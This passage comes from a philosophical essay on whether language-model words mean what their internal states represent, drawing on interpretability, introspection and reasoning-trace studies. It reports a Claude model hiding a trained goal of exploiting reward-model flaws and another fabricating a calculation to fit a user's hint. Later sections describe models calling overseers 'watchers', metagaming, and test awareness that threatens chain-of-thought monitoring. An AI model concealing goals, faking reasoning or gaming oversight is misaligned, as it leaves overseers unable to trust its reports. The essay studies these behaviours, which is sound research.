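| The model represents its own method, but wrongly | Editing that representation changes the explanation and not the sum |
| The model represents its method correctly and writes something else | Suppressing whatever stands in the way brings out the correct explanation |
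| The model has no representation of its method, and the explanation imitates other explanations | Changing how the model adds leaves the explanation as it was |

The label is the easiest to test. Suppose an experimenter replaces the state for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with one for "ends in 3 plus ends in 1", and leaves the rough size at 92. If the model carries, the answer should be 84, because the last digits now give 4 with nothing to carry and the tens give 3 + 5 = 8. If it combines the rough size with the last digit, the answer should be 94. The researchers made a similar swap while the model was completing the year in a journal citation. Replacing "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, but both sums carry a 1, so the result fits either account.

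Anthropic also admits that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, so the model might carry the 1 in a part of the network that nobody traced. A network can have more than one correct description, but carrying and the two paths predict different results for the same experiment, so they can't both be correct descriptions of the same mechanism.

Insincerity is the hardest to establish. Concepts for estimating and for last digits could be active while the model writes its explanation, but active concepts don't show which claim a system is representing, as Chalmers argues, or whether it believes that claim. An insincere model would have to represent that it used the two paths, treat this as true, and still write that it carried the 1. Williams and colleagues list as an open question whether current models have the states that lying requires.

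Researchers trained a version of Claude to exploit known flaws in the reward models that score its answers, and this model is a better candidate for insincerity. Anthropic reports that the model tended not to reveal this goal when asked, even though features representing the flaws were active inside it. Suppressing those features made the model exploit the flaws less often, so they contributed to the behaviour. But training had also penalised the model for mentioning the flaws, and it might have learned to avoid the topic without representing its answers as misleading.

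Imitation seems the most likely explanation for the arithmetic reply, given how models learn to explain sums. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues compare the reply to experiments on "choice blindness". In these experiments, a participant chooses a photograph, the experimenter secretly switches it for another, and the participant explains why she chose the one she is now holding. Her explanation is sincere and fluent, but it can't be an account of how she actually chose. Nobody concludes that her words have changed meaning to describe what really happened in her brain.

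### Planting a state and asking about it

An experimenter can test whether a model's self-report depends on the state it describes by putting a known state into the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) recorded activations just before Claude models answered requests such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector for the concept. He then told a model that he might inject a thought into it, added the vector partway through the network, and asked whether it detected anything.

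At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. Anthropic's publicly released models made no false detections in 100 trials without an injection. The vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions it would normally answer "no", so they weren't simply making it agreeable.

Lindsey sets four conditions for a genuine introspective report. It must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. That causal link must not run through text the model has already written, since a model could notice that it keeps mentioning bread by reading its own output, as anyone else could. Finally, the model must register the state as its own before reporting it. Suppose an injected vector only makes the word "love" more likely. A model asked what is on its mind might begin "I am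 thinking about" out of habit and then print "love" because of the vector. The sentence would be correct, but the model would not have recognised anything. So Lindsey asked whether the model detected a thought, a question it can't answer just by printing the injected word. He still considers the evidence indirect, and says he did not demonstrate the last condition.

In another experiment, on intentions, Lindsey made it look as if the model had answered a question with an irrelevant word such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually replied that it was an accident. When he added the vector for "bread" to the activations from before the word, Opus 4.1 became more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Adding the vector after the word did not have this effect. So whether a model says it meant a word can depend on its state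 before the word, which is when Hattiangadi and Schoubye's implicit intentions would have to exist. But the model's report was wrong, since Lindsey had supplied the word himself.

Later studies have separated detecting a state from identifying it. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, again found moderate rates of detection with no false alarms across a variety of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model was responding as the assistant it had learned to be in later training. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open-source models. These models often detected that something unusual had happened but could not reliably identify it, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words like "apple". Training can improve the ability. *Training Introspective Behavior*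 (2025) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters correctly named an injected "volcano" concept after training that had not included it.

The wrong guesses illustrate the argument from misreporting more clearly than the arithmetic does. Suppose an experimenter injects "volcano" and the model prints "I detect an injected thought about apples." The injected state helps cause the whole sentence. The sentence is right that a thought was injected, and it is wrong about the thought's subject only because "apples" still means apples. If the word took its meaning from the injected state, it would mean volcanoes, the guess would be correct, and Lederman and Mahowald would have found no wrong guesses.

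### States that a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which internal states a model can report at all. For each layer, they measured how a small change in an activation h changes the activations at the last layer, at the same position and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. This average is a matrix J. The lens score for a token w is then roughly

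score(w) = u(w) · J h

where u(w) is the vector that the network uses at its last step to score w. A high score means that h tends to make the model print w at some point, even if it isn't about to do so now.

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The word "Soccer" scored highly just before the model gave it as the answer. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model named rugby. To test whether other internal states had the same effect, they split ordinary concept vectors into the part that the lens could express in a few words and the remainder. The expressible part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of a typical vector's variance, but swapping it brought the new word into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder.

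A model's reports can depend on different internal states from its other behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model passages in Spanish and swapped its internal directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. The results were similar for eight passages.

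An output can agree with one internal state and disagree with another, so it is unclear what disagreeing with "the" internal state would mean. The answer "French" agrees with the state that led to it and disagrees with whatever kept the model's prose in Spanish. Someone who thinks that internal states determine what the answer means would have to choose between them. If "French" has its ordinary English meaning, the answer is false because the passage is in Spanish.

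We also can't use the lens to decide what a word means, because it labels a state with the words that the state tends to produce, and so relies on those words already having a meaning. It has only one direction for each token, so "bat" gets the same direction whichever sense the model is representing, although directions for words such as "wings" or "cricket" might appear alongside it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens misses many concepts that take more than one token to name, and that a list of active words doesn't show how those words fit together. According to the published commentaries, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

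The study may help explain why some self-descriptions are better than others. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. If the model explained its answer by listing those numbers, the explanation would match the steps the network took. Dehaene and colleagues say that human introspection is also largely limited to slow, step-by-step calculations. But a match isn't enough to make the explanation a report of those steps, because any textbook would give the same ones. An experimenter would have to replace the 21 inside the network with another number and see whether the explanation changed.

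### Reasoning on the page

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In a few cases, Anthropic compared this written reasoning with the computation it traced inside the model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, features for the square root of 64 were active as it wrote that step. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it.

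In another version, the last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5, and a user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the circuits showed that it had worked backwards by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new one. In the square root problem, the model kept to the correct value whatever the user suggested.

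These results are about how the model produced its sentences, which is not what most of the sentences themselves are about. "The square root of 64 is 8" is about numbers, and it would be true even if the model had guessed it. "The cosine is 0.8" is also about numbers, not about the user, even if the model worked backwards from the user's hint. What the network did can make a sentence false only if the sentence describes how the model got its answer, as "I used a calculator" does. Readers naturally assume that the written steps led to the answer, but this is an assumption about why the model wrote them, and it can be wrong even if every step is correct.

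Written steps can also be part of the process they describe, because the model reads its own text as it continues. Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active lens directions from Sonnet 4.5 and gave it school mathematics problems. The altered model did considerably better when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. They suggest that the written working held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations. If a model writes "4 + 17 = 21" and the later computation uses that 21, the step is both a true statement about numbers and part of how the model reached its answer.

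### "I think" and "I am unsure"

If a chatbot prints "I think a bat is stuck in the window", the words "I think" may only weaken the claim about the window, without describing anything inside the chatbot. People often use the phrase this way, and a listener who replies "No, it's a kite" is disagreeing about what is in the window, not about the speaker's mind. "I am unsure whether it's a bat" more plainly describes the speaker. Since English allows "I think" to be either a hedge or a self-description, a model's internal states might help to settle which one a particular use is.

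The network's own probabilities, the obvious candidate for the state behind "I am unsure", are probabilities of tokens. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 and "The", as in "The capital is Canberra", a probability of 0.45. The model is undecided about the wording, not the city. A credence, as Chalmers uses the word, is a degree of belief in a proposition, so it would have to stay the same however the proposition is worded.

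Good calibration doesn't show that a model is reporting its own uncertainty either. If a model is right 70 per cent of the time when it prints "I'm 70 per cent sure", its words are useful, but it may be relying on how difficult such questions usually are. Its words have to be caused by how strongly its internal states support this particular answer. To test for this, an experimenter could leave the question unchanged, weaken the internal information that supports the answer, and see whether the model expresses doubt more often before it has written any answer that it could read back.

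Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a circuit that produces refusals such as "I can't answer that". The circuit is active by default, and features for familiar names switch it off. The model declined to name the sport of an invented person called Michael Batkin, but after the researchers activated the "known answer" features, it replied that he plays chess. Its admissions of ignorance therefore depend on an internal state, but that state seems to track whether the name is familiar. The refusal is sometimes wrongly switched off when the name is familiar but the model has little other information about the person. "I don't know" still has its ordinary English meaning, not "I haven't come across that name", and the model can print it despite having the answer or give an answer it doesn't have.

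## Words that have no settled public meaning

A chatbot's "I don't know" keeps its ordinary meaning because English speakers have long used the phrase that way. A name that a model has just made up has no history of use to settle its meaning. If internal states ever help determine what a word refers to, they should be more likely to do so for a name like this.

### A new name for Robespierre

Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, to play a guessing game in which it picked a historical person, made up an unrelated name for them, and stated true facts about them using only that name. ChatGPT wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet in support of the third estate, took part in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed at the end of the Reign of Terror. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to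 Robespierre, although probably nobody used it for him in the training data.

In their second case, Lederman and Mahowald assume that a model can draw a new picture out of text characters, make up names for its parts, and describe the picture using those names, and they ask what would follow. Unlike Robespierre, who appears in the training data under his own name, these parts didn't exist until the model drew them.

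New names raise the novel reference problem for the view that language models are like libraries or photocopiers, which only pass on what people have written. On that view, a model's words can have only derived meaning, and a new name has no earlier uses to derive its meaning from.

Perhaps someone's intention determines the referent. It could be the intention of the people who rate a chatbot's answers during training, but Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that models without this training could play the game well enough. It could also be the designers' intention, since the makers of a thermometer can intend it to display even temperatures that nobody has thought about. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes a similar case, in which a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and their bank's computer sends messages to "Samuel". The paper holds that each message refers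 to one of them, although no employee has either man in mind. But the father filled in a form that connected his name to his account, and nobody did anything like that for "Marion Starlight".

The user who wrote the prompt presumably intended the new name to refer to whoever the text described. Lederman and Mahowald reply with the case of a program that feeds random strings to a model and happens to produce the same prompt. They judge that the model's "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre, even though nobody had asked for a name. They find it more promising to appeal to the reader, as Cappelen and Dever's earlier book does. But if wind made a pattern in sand that looked like a sentence, it would be just as easy to read and would mean nothing.

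A defender of derived meaning can also reply more simply that people can introduce a name by description, as when the police use "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. The long-established words "Committee of Public Safety" might likewise pick out the person the new name refers to. This reply works even better for the picture. If the model writes "Call the tall shape on the left Zorp", a reader can tell from the old words alone which shape Zorp is.

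The description of Marion Starlight is less decisive. The most famous pamphlet about the third estate was by Sieyès, who survived the Terror. Saint-Just served on the Committee with Robespierre and was guillotined on the same day. If the model had picked Saint-Just and got some facts wrong, it might have written the same text. When two people play this game, its public rules make the guess "Saint-Just" right if he is the person the other player privately picked.

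A researcher could look for a state that represents Robespierre while the model writes its clues, replace it with one for Saint-Just, keep the printed words the same, and see which guess the model accepts. If the unedited model accepted "Robespierre" in 98 of 100 runs and the edited model usually accepted "Saint-Just", that would be good evidence that the model had made something like a choice. If the unedited model accepted either name about equally often, it had probably made no choice, and the name would have no definite referent unless the description alone could supply one.

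### Whether the model intended anything

Lederman and Mahowald think the simplest explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This explains what it has written and predicts how it would answer further questions. According to interpretationism, a theory associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well. On this view, a person buying coffee has a desire for coffee because that desire explains the purchase far more simply than cell biology does. A falling apple has no desire to reach the ground, since gravity predicts its movements better than such a desire would.

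If interpretationism is true, then, coined names are evidence that models have intentions. Lederman and Mahowald add that anyone with some confidence in interpretationism should become more confident that models have them. Let A be the claim that models have intentions and I be interpretationism:

P(A) = P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)

Suppose someone gives interpretationism a probability of 0.2. The coined names raise her probability for A given interpretationism from 0.5 to 0.8, while her probability for A without interpretationism stays at 0.1. Her overall probability for A then rises only from 0.18 to 0.24. Someone already sure that language models intend nothing could instead use the argument in reverse and conclude that interpretationism is false.

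According to interpretationism, a system's inner workings don't make it a believer. A Robespierre state would only be evidence of how the model would behave in untested cases. The implicit intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe, by contrast, consist of internal states connected to behaviour. The same experiment would therefore give an interpretationist evidence about what the output means, while on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view it might reveal part of what gives the output its meaning.

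### Training a model to respond to a new word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues add new words to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model. Each word is a new token with its own input embedding. The researchers freeze everything else, so the model responds exactly as before to any text without the new words. Three of them had proposed the method earlier that year in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, as a way to name both human and machine concepts.

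To make the new word, here called "dap", produce one-sentence answers, the researchers add "Give me a dap answer" to hundreds of questions. They pair each question with a one-sentence response and the model's usual, much longer one. Training then adjusts the numbers in the embedding for "dap" until the short response becomes more probable, both in absolute terms and relative to the long one.

They score the result by how much of the gap it closes:

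score = (x − b) / (t − b)

The score measures how far the new word moves the model's average from its usual value towards the average in the training examples, as a percentage of the distance between them. Gemma usually averaged 42.9 sentences and the examples averaged 1.2, so the score of 98 per cent for this word means that Gemma averaged about 2 sentences with it. The average score across seven concepts was 92 per cent, although a word for longer answers reached only 36 per cent.

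Hewitt and colleagues also asked Gemma what its new words meant. It described the word trained to produce wrong answers as involving "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", though they had never trained it on descriptions of the words. To test an explanation, they substituted it for the new word in the prompt and measured whether the model behaved the same way. Longer explanations, which a stronger model compiled from Gemma's answers to twelve questions, closed an average of 83 per cent of the gap in behaviour, compared with 39 per cent for the best single-word synonyms.

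An explanation can pass this check by having the right effect without being quite correct. The explanation compiled for the wrong-answer word scored 127 per cent, more than the word itself, but it consisted of instructions to give random words, strings of characters and misspellings, which are not part of what "incorrect" means. Some of the synonyms may also have come from the embedding that training started with. For a word meant to make the model say "like" very often, Gemma's synonyms were "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", which had almost no effect. Training for that word had started with the embedding for "single".

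One of the synonyms for the one-sentence word was "lack". When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for Gemini-2.5-Flash, another Google model, fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning that it has a similar effect on models to the original word, though the two seem unrelated to a human reader. They note that it doesn't share a piece of spelling with any synonym for brevity they know of, such as "laconic".

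Gemma's response to "Give me a lack answer" doesn't show that "lack" means "brief" in its output. The request is barely English, and a person given it might also produce an answer that leaves a lot out. To show that the word had a second meaning for the model, a researcher would have to find the effect in ordinary sentences. If Gemma can still explain that penguins lack teeth, and treats this as a claim about what penguins don't have, "lack" has its usual meaning there.

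The new words appear only in prompts, because the experiment didn't allow the model to print them. If the model could print them, theories of meaning would imply different meanings for the word for longer answers. The researchers trained that word to produce long answers, so someone who thinks that function fixes meaning can say that it means "long" and works badly. Someone who looks only at the word's role in the model might say that it means "somewhat longer".

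### Watchers, marinade and Redwood

When some models write out their reasoning, they use odd words that nobody chose. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Words such as "marinade", "vantage", "illusions" and "overshadow" appeared far more often in the models' reasoning than in ordinary web text. Some had fairly stable uses. "Watchers" often stood for human overseers, and "fudge" was associated with breaking rules. The use of others, such as "illusions", shifted from one passage to the next.

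Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding only the final answer. In Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, the probability of an answer y to a question x is a sum over every possible piece of reasoning z:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

Suppose a model reaches the right answer 90 per cent of the time whether it writes "the grooming costs $20" or "the dog costs $20". Its expected reward is 0.9 either way, so training that rewards only right answers doesn't discourage the second wording. Sullivan and Koller prove that such training sets no upper limit on how far a model's language can drift from human language, whereas training on written examples does.

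But their measure of drift concerns how probable the model finds human wording, not what the words mean. Suppose people write "big" and "large" equally often, and a model writes "big" with probability q. The drift is

−0.5 × ln(4q(1 − q))

This is 0 when q is one half, 1.6 when q is 0.01, and grows without limit as q approaches 0. A model that nearly always wrote "large" would have drifted far without using any word in a new sense.

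Sullivan and Koller do give an example that seems to involve meaning. A small model wrote about the cost of a dog when the problem concerned the cost of grooming it. They say the reference of its terms had changed, but the model may simply have made a mistake, or used "the dog" loosely, as a groomer might when telling a customer the poodle is forty dollars. A researcher could ask the model what the owner paid for the dog. If it answers with the grooming price, it has probably confused the two. If it says the problem doesn't mention this, it was probably using the phrase loosely.

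Sullivan and Koller also argue that if a model reached right answers after reasoning that was wrong when read as English, its interpretation of the reasoning must have changed. The model might instead have ignored the reasoning. Sullivan and Koller checked that their own models used it, but anyone making this argument about another model would need to check that model too.

A model's unusually frequent use of a word isn't good evidence that the word has a new meaning. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the origin of "wait", which many reasoning models write before they reconsider a step. In 17 of 18 training runs that started with models without this habit and rewarded them for their answers, "wait" stayed almost absent, even though accuracy generally rose a great deal. Most of the models that used the word had picked it up from training text.

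To find out what "wait" signals, Kou and colleagues give a model some correct steps and, separately, the same steps with an arithmetic error. They count how often "wait" or a similar word follows within two sentences. How well the words separate the two cases is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations. To take invented figures, rates of 50 per cent after an error and 16 per cent after correct steps give a d′ of about 1. Rates of 93 and 31 per cent give about 2, so the words distinguish errors better although false alarms have nearly doubled. Kou and colleagues found a change in this direction when the open model OLMo-3 learned from rewards. The word had become a better sign of an error, but it need not have changed its meaning. A person's "wait" also often signals a mistake, and it still only asks someone to pause.

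In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that its models increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for things outside the scenario in the prompt, such as a system that might be grading the models. "Watchers" would probably pass a similar test in which scenarios differ only in whether someone checks the answers. But calling overseers "watchers" is hardly a misuse of English, and "scoreboard" could be an ordinary metaphor.

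It is harder to tell what GPT-5 means by "Redwood". METR, an organisation that evaluates models, found that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was in a test but wrongly attributed the test to others, such as the safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI points out that this may not be a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything connected with AI safety or evaluation. "Redwood wrote this test" is false if the word still refers to the organisation, but may be true if it has become a general word for safety evaluators, as some people say "hoover" for any vacuum cleaner.

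| Test | "Redwood" names the organisation | "Redwood" means any safety evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what follows from "Redwood wrote this test" | The model infers facts about Redwood Research | It infers only that safety evaluators wrote the test |
| Say in the prompt that another group wrote the test | It stops calling the author "Redwood" | It may go on doing so |
| Replace the word with "the evaluators" in its reasoning | Steps that depend on who the evaluators are change | The later steps stay much the same |
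| Insert the activation at "Redwood" into a news story | The model continues as if the story named Redwood Research | It continues as if the story said "evaluators" |

A single row would not settle whether the word has a new meaning, since the activation might resemble the one for "evaluators" only because the model wrongly believes that Redwood Research wrote the test. The case for a new meaning would be strongest if the model used the word the same way across many conversations and an internal state had the matching effect in each. An occasional use that didn't fit could then still be a mistake.

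A new meaning also needs something like a practice. Earlier uses of "Redwood" in a model's reasoning can affect later steps, and training may preserve a use that helps. This resembles Millikan's account of words that people keep reproducing because they are useful, except that here the same system produces and reads the words. Each training run might produce its own dialect. Sullivan and Koller tested three kinds of small model. In two of them, separately trained copies were worse at guessing one another's answers from partial reasoning after training on rewards than after training on written examples. In the third, they were better.

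Words like "illusions" may support neither reading. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a Cognitive Revolution interview about this research, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research describes a vocabulary whose meanings shift with context and never become fixed. Commenters on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a LessWrong forum post, disagree about why this vocabulary arises. One regards repetitions such as "disclaim disclaim" as useless habits. Another attributes them mainly to later safety training, but thinks that training on rewards had already changed what some words were used for.

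One test is to delete the odd passages. Sullivan and Koller report that a 2025 study by Jose found that this made models perform considerably worse. But the words might help without meaning anything, because each extra token gives the network another position at which to compute, and a meaningless token could do that too. A better test would replace "marinade" with other words while keeping the number of tokens the same. If most replacements did no harm, the word was probably filler. If only certain related words worked, such as words to do with delay, that would be some evidence that "marinade" had acquired a meaning.

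### Contents without human words

In the final chapter of *Going Whole Hog*, which they present as speculative, Cappelen and Dever ask whether language models could express "alien content", meaning content that is inaccessible to people. They argue that tests designed for human minds would be poor at detecting minds with different contents. If such contents exist, some of the features that researchers can't label might represent them.

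Researchers can fail to label a feature for many reasons. The feature might be a by-product of the dictionary they chose, mix two familiar things, or represent nothing. Its content might also take a paragraph to describe, since people can express things they have no word for. They can also use a word for something they can't recognise, as Putnam's speaker does with "elm".

Hewitt and colleagues trained one of their new words to make Gemma give answers that a stronger Gemini model would rate as more probable than Gemma's usual answer. Gemma succeeded 67 per cent of the time with the new word and 28 per cent with a handful of examples in the prompt. Probably nobody could reliably pick out such answers by reading them, although they can be described in plain English.

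By Harding's criteria, a researcher would have to say what an unlabelled feature carried information about before she could show that it had content. Her description could usually serve as a label. But she might have only a measurement or a computer program, which would let people refer to the content without really grasping it. The best evidence for alien content would be that such a measurement kept predicting what the feature did, while people who had studied many examples still couldn't.

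Even then, the content would not become the meaning of an English sentence the model printed, because convention determines what English sentences mean. The model would need a new word to express the content, and people might use that word by deferring to the model about its meaning.

When a model's representations don't match a familiar concept, there is often a simpler explanation, which is that researchers tested the wrong concept. OpenAI tried to change a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations along a direction meant to separate "evaluation" from "deployment". In some tests, adjusting them either way removed the bad behaviour, and OpenAI took this as support for its view that the contrast was the wrong concept for that model. It proposed a different concept, reasoning about oversight or feedback from outside the scenario. English had no convenient word for this, so OpenAI borrowed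 "metagaming" from tabletop games.
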